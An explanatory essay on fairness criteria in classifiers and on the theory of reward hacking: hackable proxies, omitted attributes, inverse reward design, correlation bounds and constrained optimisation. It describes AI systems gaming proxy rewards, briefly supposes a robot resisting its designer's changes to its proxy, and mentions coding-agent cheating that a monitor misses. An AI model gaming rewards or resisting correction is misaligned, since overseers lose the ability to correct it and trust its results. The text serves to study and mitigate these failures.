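A classifier can also satisfy parity for race and for sex while excluding people with certain combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects only Black men and White women. The table shows its selections from 100 people in each subgroup.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
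|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

If half the people in each subgroup are qualified, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for sex, even though it never selects Black women or White men. The name *fairness gerrymandering* comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

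Real cases are less extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research from 2019 in which several common techniques also often passed tests on single groups but failed on combinations of them. One of these techniques, reweighting, gives some people's records more influence during training and is the method used in the IBM code sample.

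Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144 combinations, and most datasets would have few or no people in many of them. Nor can a designer demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because an imperfect classifier will always be unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask the designer to specify a family of subgroups based on protected attributes such as race, sex and age. For statistical parity, each subgroup $g$ in the family must satisfy

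$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the designer's tolerance. In the table, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. A tolerance of 0.01 would rule this out. But a subgroup with 1% of the population would pass even if the classifier rejected all its members, because 0.01 × 0.5 is only 0.005. The formula gives small groups less weight because their rates are hard to estimate from limited data. As a result, the smallest minorities get the least protection.

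To train a classifier under this rule, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. The Learner proposes a classifier, and the Auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation and adds a penalty for it. The Learner then looks for a classifier with few errors and small penalties, and the two repeat this for many rounds. The final classifier makes each decision using a classifier picked at random from all the rounds. If both algorithms can solve their search problems, the final classifier provably comes close to the most accurate one that obeys the rule, and the number of steps stays manageable as the dataset grows.

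The Auditor's search is the difficult part. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is essentially equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose the classifier selects half of all applicants. Anyone who can guess its decisions noticeably better than chance, knowing only race, sex and age, has found a subgroup that it treats differently. Under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time on every dataset, even for subgroups as simple as "Black, female and over 60".

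Ordinary learning methods often find good answers to such problems anyway. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression for both players to train classifiers on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. The classifiers wrongly selected unqualified cases at roughly equal rates across a very large family of subgroups, while still making useful predictions. But an Auditor that relies on these methods may miss a mistreated subgroup, so a clean audit does not prove that none exists. Checking more subgroups does not prevent levelling down either, since a classifier that rejects everyone treats every subgroup equally.

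### Fairness to one person

Equal error rates across groups don't guarantee that any individual is treated fairly. In Penn Engineering's interview *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024), Kearns describes a creditworthy person whom a lender turns down. That person's only consolation is that the lender turns down creditworthy people from other groups at the same rate. Kearns thinks most people would consider such definitions of fairness necessary but not sufficient.

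Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule about pairs of people instead. If $M(x)$ gives person $x$'s chances of each outcome, the classifier must satisfy

$$D\bigl(M(x), M(y)\bigr) \le d(x, y)$$

for every two people $x$ and $y$. Here $d$ measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the decision, and $D$ measures how much their chances differ. In the hiring example, a qualified person has a 0.4 chance of a job in group A and a 0.2 chance in group B. If $d$ treats equally qualified people as identical, the rule forbids that difference.

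The rule permits a lottery that gives all 200 applicants a 0.2 chance, because everyone's chances are the same. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by looking for the classifier that best serves its user's aims within the rule, so an employer that wants qualified staff would not choose a lottery. Someone must also supply the similarity measure $d$. They consider this one of the most challenging parts of their approach and expect the measure to be only society's best current approximation. A biased test score would be a poor basis for $d$, because it would make equally able people look different.

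### When more loans do harm

A rule can also distribute opportunities equally and still leave the people it was meant to help worse off. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined how a single round of decisions affects a group. They found that common fairness rules do not generally improve the group's position, and can harm it in cases where decisions made without such a rule would not.

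Loans can show how this happens. Suppose a borrower's credit score rises by 50 points if they repay and falls by 100 if they default. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it profits only from people whose chance is above 80%. Group B has 100 applicants:

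| Chance of repaying | Applicants in B | Average change in score per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +35 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 60 | −55 | −2.5 |

Group A has 900 applicants, of whom 540 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance. With no fairness rule, the lender makes 540 loans in group A (60% of the group) and 20 in group B. Group B's scores rise by an expected total of 700 points.

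Statistical parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group. The lender makes so much from A that its most profitable choice is to keep lending to 60% of A and raise B's share to 60%. It therefore makes 20 loans to people in B who have only a 30% chance of repaying. The expected change in B's scores is 700 + 100 − 1,100, a loss of 300 points. More lending helps B up to 40 loans, which would have raised its total by 800 points, and harms it beyond that.

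Equal opportunity works better in this example. If "qualified" means "would repay", the lender's most profitable way to equalise recall is to make 40 loans in B and about 422 in A. B's scores then rise by 800 points, though many good applicants in A lose their loans. With different numbers, equal opportunity could also do harm, so a designer cannot pick a safe rule without knowing how loans affect recipients.

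Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules help in more cases when measurement error makes a group look less likely to repay than it is. For example, if the applicants in B who seem to have a 30% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance, the extra loans raise their scores. The SAT similarly understated what the college applicants with low scores could do.

Later researchers have tried to build these effects into the rule. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that limits the probability of producing a classifier with unfair long-term effects. Such methods need data on what happened to people after earlier decisions. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the pool of loan applicants changes with the economy, so a lender has to keep checking a classifier that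 was fair at launch. The designer also has to decide what counts as a good effect. A credit score is easy to track, but it is only a proxy for whether a loan improved someone's life.

### Why a designer has to choose

Requiring every measure at once is usually impossible, so it is not a general solution to these problems. Researchers proved this after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica alleged that the program was biased against Black defendants. According to Kearns, the company behind the program replied that it had built in racial fairness, but by a different definition. Researchers then asked whether any program could satisfy both definitions.

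The table gives invented results for a program that labels some defendants high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those labelled, share who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Of those who reoffend, share labelled | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Of those who do not reoffend, share labelled | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

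A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program labels the same share of reoffenders high-risk in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in the other group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such measures cannot all be equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $V$ the share of labelled people who reoffend, $R$ the share of reoffenders whom the program labels, and $F$ the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels. By counting the people in each category, we get

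$$F = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-V}{V}\cdot R$$

If $V$ and $R$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, $F$ must also differ, unless the program never labels a non-reoffender ($V = 1$) or never labels a reoffender ($R = 0$).

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. It considers three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

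The reason takes only a little algebra. Let $u$ be the average score of reoffenders and $v$ the average score of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share who reoffend, so

$$pu + (1-p)v = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,v = p\,(1-u)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when $v$ is 0 and $u$ is 1. Prediction is then perfect, because every reoffender has a score of 1 and every non-reoffender has a score of 0. Even a perfect program would violate statistical parity, because it would label 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

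If two groups reoffend at nearly the same rate, a program can come close to meeting all the requirements, so these results do not make large gaps inevitable. The results concern recorded reoffending, which includes only people who were caught. If the police watch one group more closely, part of the difference in $p$ may come from that closer policing.

When the rates differ, the designer has to decide which errors matter most. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. If the police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, so the designer has good reason to equalise false matches. If officials use it to check that migrants are complying with their visas, a missed match can look like a breach and lead to deportation, so missed matches matter more.

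Anyone who chooses a fairness measure must also decide which groups to compare. Kearns warns that a lender who equalises wrongful rejections between Black and White applicants may increase discrimination by sex. Researchers can calculate how much each option reduces accuracy or fairness, but he argues that society has to decide which trade-off is acceptable for each use.

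## What can be proved about optimising a proxy

The conflicts between fairness measures follow from arithmetic, so they arise whatever algorithm a designer uses. Researchers have looked for equally general results about when raising a proxy can lower the true reward, when it must, and how a designer who cannot write down the true reward might limit the damage.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

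Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

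In one example, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its return is the total value of the rooms it cleans. The table gives the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No change that raises the proxy leaves fewer rooms clean |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together on the proxy |
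| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom are worth 2.5, but the kitchen alone is worth 3 |

A proxy can therefore leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms and still be safe, as long as the missing details don't add up to too much. But it is hard to tell whether a proxy is safe by looking at the proxy alone. In the last two rows, the proxy is the same and only the true value of a clean kitchen changes.

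### Why random choices remove the safe proxies

This robot either cleans a room or does not. Many learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. With such policies, even the proxy in the top row is hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and does so on half of all days, both returns become 0.5, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

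Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is trivial, or if both rank all policies identically. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies because it adds the same constant to every policy's return.

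The result follows because a policy's return is linear in its *visit counts*. The visit count for an action in a state is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the matching visit count. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the probabilities of cleaning each room.

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the list of proxy values, $\mathbf{t}$ the list of true values and $\theta$ the angle between them as vectors. Suppose the robot shifts its probabilities by a small multiple of

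$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{p}}{|\mathbf{p}|} - \frac{\mathbf{t}}{|\mathbf{t}|}$$

Because returns are linear, the proxy return changes in proportion to $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{d} = |\mathbf{p}|(1-\cos\theta)$ and the true return in proportion to $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{d} = -|\mathbf{t}|(1-\cos\theta)$. The proxy return therefore rises and the true return falls unless $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ point in the same direction. For example, with true values of 1, 1, 1 and proxy values of 1, 1, 0, the robot could clean the attic 1% more often and the kitchen 2% less often. In most environments the visit counts cannot change independently, since a robot must enter a room before cleaning it, but the same reasoning applies to the possible changes.

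A robot that either always or never cleans each room can't make such small shifts. It can only switch between eight policies, and a switch may not be in any of the harmful directions.

Considering only good policies, on the grounds that training should discard the bad ones, does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and for policies that are nearly, but not fully, deterministic. It holds because both sets leave room for small shifts in every direction.

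The result is more encouraging if the robot has only a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them have different visit counts, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie makes some policies equal but reverses none. Skalse and colleagues show that the change can be chosen so that this reward is not trivial.

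However, a designer would need to know the true reward to follow this recipe. There may also be little to simplify. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could rank only one pair of the four non-random policies as equal. Ranking three as equal made all four equal.

### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either one. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because a robot could score badly on dishes and solve climate change instead. This pair is no reason for concern, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that. A simple policy with a low proxy score and a high true score matters more, because it may appear early in training and lead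 the designer to trust the proxy, and further optimisation may then replace it with something worse.

The definition also ignores the size of the loss. A robot that fully maximises the proxy 1, 1, 0 always cleans at least two of the three rooms, the attic and the bedroom, which many designers would accept. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals whose loss exceeds some threshold, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to come up in training. The weighting would require a theory of which policies training produces, and they did not have one.

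They still conclude that developers should use a reward learned from human judgements to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it, because such a reward is almost certainly hackable.

### When a proxy leaves something out

If a proxy is hackable, optimising it could do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising a proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase at once. The designer writes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps improving the proxy in any way the resources allow.

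The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the proxy includes only revenue and quality.

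Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no amount can fall below zero, and that the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Stage | Revenue, quality | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
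| Later | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because a small loss of diversity and well-being allows a large gain in revenue and quality. This trade-off steadily worsens. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy removes about 12% of the utility that remained, and the system ends up worse than it started.

If the process settles down, the omitted attributes always end at their minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This need not be harmful. If revenue and well-being were worth one point per unit and shared a fixed budget of 10 units, the total would be 10 points however the system divided the budget.

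Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two conditions for a serious loss of utility. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states with at least that utility must be compact. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before or takes more resources to produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises.

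### Keeping the omitted attributes from running down

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the robot needs information about what to leave unchanged, and there may be no permitted change that improves the proxy. In the recommendation example, all the resources are in use from the beginning, so a system that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 cannot improve revenue and quality.

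Another remedy is for the designer to rewrite the proxy at each check so that it includes the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, these are revenue and quality, so the original proxy was a good choice. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worthwhile, and the designer should switch the system off.

This remedy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks it. A wasteful robot could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designer's next check, so the safest option is never to switch such a robot on. The designer must also remain able to change the proxy, which a robot might have reason to prevent.

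Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies works better than using either alone. The designer repeatedly picks the most and least worthwhile attributes, lets the robot trade one for the other, and holds everything else fixed. If extra units of an attribute never become more valuable or easier to produce, the process reaches the best achievable state. In the example, the robot would trade well-being for revenue and diversity for quality until all four stood at 5. But at each check the designer has to know how much every attribute matters, including those that were too hard to measure in the first place.

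### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* has the robot treat the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind.

In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward does not account for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and interprets the reward literally, it has no reason to go round.

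The robot describes a route by its features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. Let $w$ be a possible list of true values for the features, $\tilde w$ the list Alice wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment. The robot's belief about the true values is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

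Here $P(w)$ is its belief before seeing the reward, and $\beta$ measures how good it thinks Alice is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the fraction is the probability that she would choose $\tilde w$ if her true values were $w$.

Suppose the training map has an eight-step route on dirt and a four-step route across grass, and the robot loses 1 point per step. Alice can write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that doesn't, which sends it across the grass. She writes the one that penalises grass. If each grass cell is truly 2 points worse for her than a dirt cell, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −12. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she would write this reward is $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-12})$, or about 98%. If she doesn't care about grass, the grass route is worth −4 and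 the probability is about 2%. A robot that initially thought both possibilities equally likely is now 98% sure that grass is bad.

Alice's choice gives the robot no information about the value of lava. Neither route crosses any lava, so its value is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the probability of her choice.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth +10 or −10, and it can take a four-step route across one lava cell or an eight-step route on dirt. On average the lava route is worth −4 and the dirt route −8, so a robot that chose the route with the higher average value would drive into the lava. The researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst plausible value. The lava route is then worth −14, so the robot takes the dirt route.

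The tests used simulated grids. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. In one version, two sensors always agreed during training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice wrote her reward using the output of a program that sorted terrain into known types. The program sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The new method did worse because the labels were not a simple weighted sum of what the robot observed, which made the true reward harder to infer.

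Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest having it ask the designer about them. Their version also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features, and it uses a simple model of designers' mistakes.

The assumption about training situations is more limiting. OpenAI's boat trained on the full CoastRunners game, including the lagoon. A boat using this method would infer that its designers probably wanted it to circle there, because the game score produces that behaviour. The method can help with situations that the designers did not foresee, but not with a loophole that was already in the training environment.

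### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues consider hackability too restrictive a basis for defining reward hacking. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would do badly, but nobody would say that it had hacked a proxy.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a *reference policy*, which is ordinary, acceptable behaviour such as human-like driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a reasonable proxy can be completely wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

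*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, uses the same assumption to calculate how bad things could get. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation. The true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus an unknown remainder, which does not correlate with the proxy under the reference policy. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest exactly where the new policy spends its extra time. This gives the bound

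$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gain in the proxy and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. For each state and action, take the new visit rate divided by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result. The average of these squares under the reference policy is $\chi^2$.

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

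$\chi^2$ rises quickly when the trained cars do more of something that human drivers rarely do. If human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on a ramp, $\chi^2$ is about 0.8 when the trained cars spend 10% of their time stopped there, and about 24 when they spend half. If human drivers never stop there, the correlation contains no information about stopping and the bound does not apply.

The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used in the traffic simulation is proportional to the square root of $\chi^2$. Language model developers already use a related penalty, but it compares only the choices a model makes in each situation, not the situations it ends up in. The 2026 method, called max-min, trains the policy to maximise the bound itself. The table compares these methods in five simulations. The reference policy scores 0 in every column. The worst case covers only behaviour that the reference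 policy sometimes shows.

| Simulation | True reward, Laidlaw's method | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min greatly improves the worst case in most of the simulations, but it earns less true reward than Laidlaw's method in three of the five. The comparison is a little unfair to max-min, because Laidlaw's method sets $r$ by checking which value gives the most true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

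The worst case for max-min was still below zero in every simulation. Its policies beat the reference policy on the true reward all five times, but the bound did not guarantee this. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would have given a better worst case, so the training also failed to maximise the worst case, which was its objective.

Assuming more about the true reward gives a stronger guarantee. A variant of max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy. Under that assumption, its worst case was 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, including the commute times and political costs that the proxies lacked, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee again did not cover the omitted attributes.

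### How often proxies fail, and how soon

Nearly every proxy is hackable, including those that work well, so a designer cannot use hackability to estimate how often proxies fail. That estimate would require a sample of the proxies people actually use and some account of which policies training tends to find. Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall for five of nine proxies, but they had built all nine to be faulty.

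Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In the recommendation example, true utility rises until the proxy reaches about 70% of its maximum. If the system had started with 5 units of everything, optimising the same proxy could only have lowered true utility. The proxy rises in both cases, so a designer who watched only the proxy could not tell them apart.

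The correlation bound comes closest to a usable warning, since it limits how far a policy can safely move from familiar behaviour. But the designer must choose $r$ in advance, and according to the 2026 paper there is no principled way to do so. People could estimate $r$ by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, though the sample would contain few examples of the rare behaviour that matters most.

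Other proofs concern the training procedure rather than its results. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards when the agent's own estimates or its human judges disagree. Singha proves that learning under this rule settles on a single solution. That solution could still earn very little true reward.

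## How to write a constraint such as fairness into an objective

Sometimes a designer knows what the proxy leaves out and can measure it. For example, a delivery robot should not bump into people, and a lender should not reject good applicants from one group more often than those from another. To combine such a requirement with the main objective, the designer can use a *penalty*, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the measured violation from the reward, or a *constraint*, which rules out any solution whose violation exceeds a limit.

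### Choosing a weight or choosing a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can follow a fast, a moderate or a slow policy. The designer wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than 2 bumps an hour. If the designer uses a penalty, a policy's score is its reward minus the penalty weight times its bumps. The last column shows the result of doubling the reward for each delivery.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Bumps per hour | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 4 | Score, weight 1, double reward |
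|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 | **7.5** | 5 | −10 | **15** |
| Moderate | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | **6** | 3 | 13 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 8 |

A weight of 0.5 selects the fast policy, which breaks the limit. A weight of 1 selects the moderate policy, and any weight above 3 selects the slow one, which makes three fewer deliveries an hour to avoid a bump that the designer would have accepted. If the reward for a delivery doubles, the range of weights that select the moderate policy shifts from between 0.75 and 3 to between 1.5 and 6, so a weight of 1 now selects the fast policy. A designer who changes the reward therefore has to check the weight again.

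With a constraint, the moderate policy ranks first in every column. The limit is in bumps per hour, so it doesn't depend on how many points a delivery earns. But differences below the limit don't affect the ranking. A policy with 7.1 deliveries and 2 bumps would beat the moderate policy, although most people would prefer the moderate policy because it has fewer bumps.

The right weight is hard to find even in a simple problem. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated company that predicts job applicants' ability from the quality of their résumés. Ability mostly lay between −3 and 3, and one group had higher ability on average than the other. Ordinary linear regression underestimated the higher-ability group and overestimated the other, and their average errors differed by 0.67. The data contained no bias,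 and the groups were equally large. The difference arose because a résumé is a noisy measure of ability, so the most accurate line pulls every prediction towards the overall average.

The researchers needed a penalty weight of about 4.9 to bring the average gap below 0.1. They found that weight by running the simulation many times, which required far more data than a real company would have. The company could choose the limit of 0.1 without this analysis, because the limit is in the same units as the predictions.

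Penalties suit harms that the designer is willing to trade off against other goals. For insulin treatment, Thomas and colleagues would firmly limit increases in dangerously low blood sugar. They would balance the amount of insulin against blood sugar control, because extra insulin does little harm by comparison.

A very large weight can turn a penalty into a constraint, but only one that holds the penalised quantity at zero. Liu and colleagues proved this for a lender whose objective includes a penalty for any difference between two groups' selection rates. With a weight of zero, the lender maximises profit alone. As the weight grows without bound, its decisions approach those of a lender that must make the rates equal.

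### Letting the algorithm adjust the weight

The *Lagrangian method* starts from a limit and searches for the weight that enforces it. Let $R(\pi)$ be the reward of policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ its cost and $d$ the limit. The learner maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

while a second rule adjusts the weight $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr\}$$

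Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is within it, but never below zero.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the delivery robot starts with a weight of 0 and chooses the fast policy. That policy exceeds the limit by 3 bumps, so the weight rises by 0.3 per round, to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. At 0.9 the moderate policy scores higher, so the robot switches to it. The moderate policy has one bump fewer than the limit, so the weight falls to 0.8 and then 0.7, where the fast policy scores higher again. From then on, the robot repeats one round of the fast policy and three of the moderate one.

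This cycle averages exactly 2 bumps and 7.75 deliveries an hour, more than the moderate policy's 7 deliveries. A robot that chose between the two policies at random, with probabilities of one quarter and three quarters, would get the same averages. The best solution under a limit on an average may therefore be a random mixture. But the robot still bumps into people five times in each fast hour. If every hour needs to stay within the limit, the designer has to write that into the constraint, and the moderate policy is then the best of the three.

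In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the limit applies to its accumulated cost. Safety-Gymnasium's simulated environments return the two numbers separately. A learning robot can't switch instantly to the best policy for each new weight on the cost, so training alternates between small changes to the policy and small changes to the weight. If the weight changes too quickly, the robot may swing between being reckless and being too cautious.

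The designer of the self-driving car could specify a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips instead of a crash penalty of 999,900 points. The algorithm would then have to measure the crash rate, which is difficult for rare events. A car that crashes on average once in 1,000 trips, ten times the permitted rate, has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a crash. If it did, the algorithm would lower the weight on crashes during those trips, even though the car was far too dangerous.

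The basic method also permits harm during training, because the weight rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. This matters little in a simulator but a lot on a real street. The limit also applies only to what the system measures, so it doesn't cover cheating that a coding agent's monitor misses.

### Turning fairness into the cost of a mistake

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applies the Lagrangian method to classifiers. The method minimises the number of mistakes subject to limits on the differences between groups. Each limit has a weight, which rises while the classifier breaks that limit. Each time the weights change, the algorithm uses them to train a new classifier.

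The weights affect training only by changing the penalty for selecting or rejecting each person. Any learning method that can penalize some mistakes more than others will therefore work, even if it contains no definition of fairness. The word "reduction" in the paper's title refers to this step, which turns a fairness problem into a series of ordinary classification problems. Kearns and colleagues later extended the approach to large families of subgroups, with their Learner and Auditor.

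Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, that an ordinary mistake costs 1, and that the classifier is selecting too many people from A. To enforce statistical parity, the weights might add 0.1 to the cost of selecting anyone in A and subtract 0.1 from the cost of selecting anyone in B. If an applicant has probability $p$ of being qualified, rejecting them costs $p$ on average, while selecting them costs

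$$(1-p) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is 0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B. Selecting someone is therefore worthwhile above a probability of 55% in A and 45% in B, instead of 50% in both.

The two adjustments cancel out when each is multiplied by its group's share of the population, so the algorithm raises the penalty for selecting people in the favoured group and lowers it for the other group. This helps explain why FairLearn, which includes this algorithm, raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other in the tests by Mittelstadt and colleagues.

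The classifier needs data on people's groups only during training. If it can't use group membership when it makes decisions, it can't apply a separate cut-off to each group, but it can learn to rely less on inputs that favour group A. This is useful where the law forbids a lender to use race as an input.

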